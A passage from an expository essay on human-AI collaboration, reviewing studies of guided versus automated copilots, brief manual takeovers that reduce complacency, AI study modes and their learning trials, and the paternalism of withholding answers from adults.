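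The comparison put full automation at a disadvantage, however. The researchers wanted to imitate the failures of real products, so their automatic copilot sometimes misapplied requests that had several parts, and the tasks required several steps. Nobody finished a task with it, so the results mainly show that guidance is better than automation that doesn't work. They are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026, which often complete much longer software tasks. If the automatic copilot had worked, the best arguments for guidance would have been that it gives users control and helps them learn.

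The evidence on control and learning is mostly what users said. Eighteen people felt more in control with the guided copilot in Sheets and 16 did in Figma, and 16 said it helped them learn the steps. The researchers saw some people reuse what they had learned in later tasks, but did not test users without a copilot. Six people preferred full automation, most of them men who worked in computing. One said he was a professional and didn't care how to draw shapes in Figma.

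Some designs keep users active by returning control to them for a period, rather than by sharing control within a single task. In 1996, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in a flight simulation like the one in the earlier complacency experiments. Midway through a session, some participants took over watching the meters from the program for ten minutes. When the program resumed, these participants caught more of its failures than those who had never taken over.

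This result, which concerns error detection, suggests that a short spell of manual work can counter complacency. However, people lose the machine's help during that spell, possibly when they are already busy, so researchers on adaptive automation have looked for ways to time the handover by how well people are doing or how much work they have.

It is less clear whether returning control preserves skills over months. Doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study still worked without AI on some days, and the study, though weak, gives no sign that occasional manual work is enough. The analyst could read one batch of documents in ten herself, which would at least show her how often the tool's summaries are wrong.

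### Do study modes help students learn?

ChatGPT's Study Mode and Google Gemini's Guided Learning guide students with questions and gradual explanations instead of giving them the full answer, according to *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI launches Study Mode for ChatGPT* describes a similar Learning Mode for Claude. These modes resemble the tutoring chatbot in the Turkish school trial.

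The modes do not always work as intended. OpenAI built its version from written instructions to the model, and warned in *Introducing study mode* that this could make it inconsistent. A college writing teacher tested it for Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT's Study Mode Through Its Paces* (2026). Study mode caught a deliberate mistake in scientific notation and explained how to fix it. But when the teacher submitted an opening paragraph, it offered a rewrite as an example, which a student could have pasted into an essay. *TeachLM* (2025), a paper about training AI models to teach, reports that all three companies' modes spent almost no time finding out what a student already knew or wanted to learn.

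The main trial of a study mode comes from its developer. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) reports that more than 300 college students preparing for two exams either had access to study mode or used sources such as Google and YouTube without AI. Students with access to study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics. There was no clear difference in neuroscience, where technical problems had reduced how long some students studied.

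These results do not show that questions and hints are better than answers, because no group used ordinary ChatGPT. An ordinary chatbot can also help. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay. They let a randomly chosen group use AI.

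On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, the students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the control group, which averaged 56.3%. The relative gain of about 13% is close to the gain in OpenAI's microeconomics exam, though the tests were different. A week later, the students who had been allowed AI were still 3.9 points ahead.

There is little independent evidence on study modes. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a randomised trial in UK schools of LearnLM, Google's teaching model, but human tutors supervised its sessions. A student using a study mode at home has no supervisor and can switch to the ordinary chatbot at any time.

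None of these trials shows whether students keep a study mode on when left to themselves. OpenAI acknowledges that students in its trial used the mode to different extents. Su and colleagues provide some indirect evidence, because their tutor ran on instructions for Gemini's guided mode. Of the 98 people who unlocked the writing assistant, only 46 asked it for anything. But the tutor stayed on until they switched it off, and by then they had already begun their essays. By contrast, a student who opens an ordinary chatbot the night before a deadline has to switch the study mode on.

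### Adults who just want the answer

Withholding an answer from an adult who asked for it is paternalistic, because it puts the designer's judgement about how she should spend her time above her own. The Figma user who didn't care about drawing shapes had a good reason to hand the work over. A lock that made him explain his design first would have treated him as a student, though he hadn't asked to learn anything.

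Letting users choose how much help they get avoids this problem, and Contractor and Reyes offer some evidence that people can choose well. They used chat logs to classify how students used AI. Of the students who used it, 61% worked with it, mainly to get explanations, while only 9% had it do the work for them and 27% did both. Those who had it do the work wrote better essays at first, but this advantage was gone when they wrote without AI a week later. The comparison is weak because that group probably had only about seven people and students chose how to use the AI. The gain for everyone who was allowed AI is much stronger evidence.

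In Liu and colleagues' fractions experiment, by contrast, most users of the assistant asked mainly for answers. Incentives may explain the difference. Contractor and Reyes told students in advance that they would be tested and that their results would affect their pay, while Liu and colleagues did neither. People may use AI as a tutor mainly when they have a reason to learn.

Good reasons do not always change what users do, though. The players in the strategy-game study kept relying on AI against their own better judgement. A setting that they chose before starting and could not change mid-game might have helped them. It would have left the choice to them but stopped them from reversing it in a moment of impatience. None of these trials tested such a setting.

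Another option is to train users instead of changing the tool. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,000 students at Bocconi University, in which access to ChatGPT and an exercise in causal reasoning improved students' work in complementary ways. The experiment measured the quality of an assignment, so it does not show that training makes people better at catching an AI's mistakes.

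The paternalism objection is also weaker when other people rely on the work. If the town council requires the analyst to write down her own view before she sees the tool's recommendation, the rule is there to protect the residents who would live behind the barrier. She may find it tedious, but the council pays her for her judgement and is entitled to ask for it. The council should drop the rule if it doesn't lead to better decisions.
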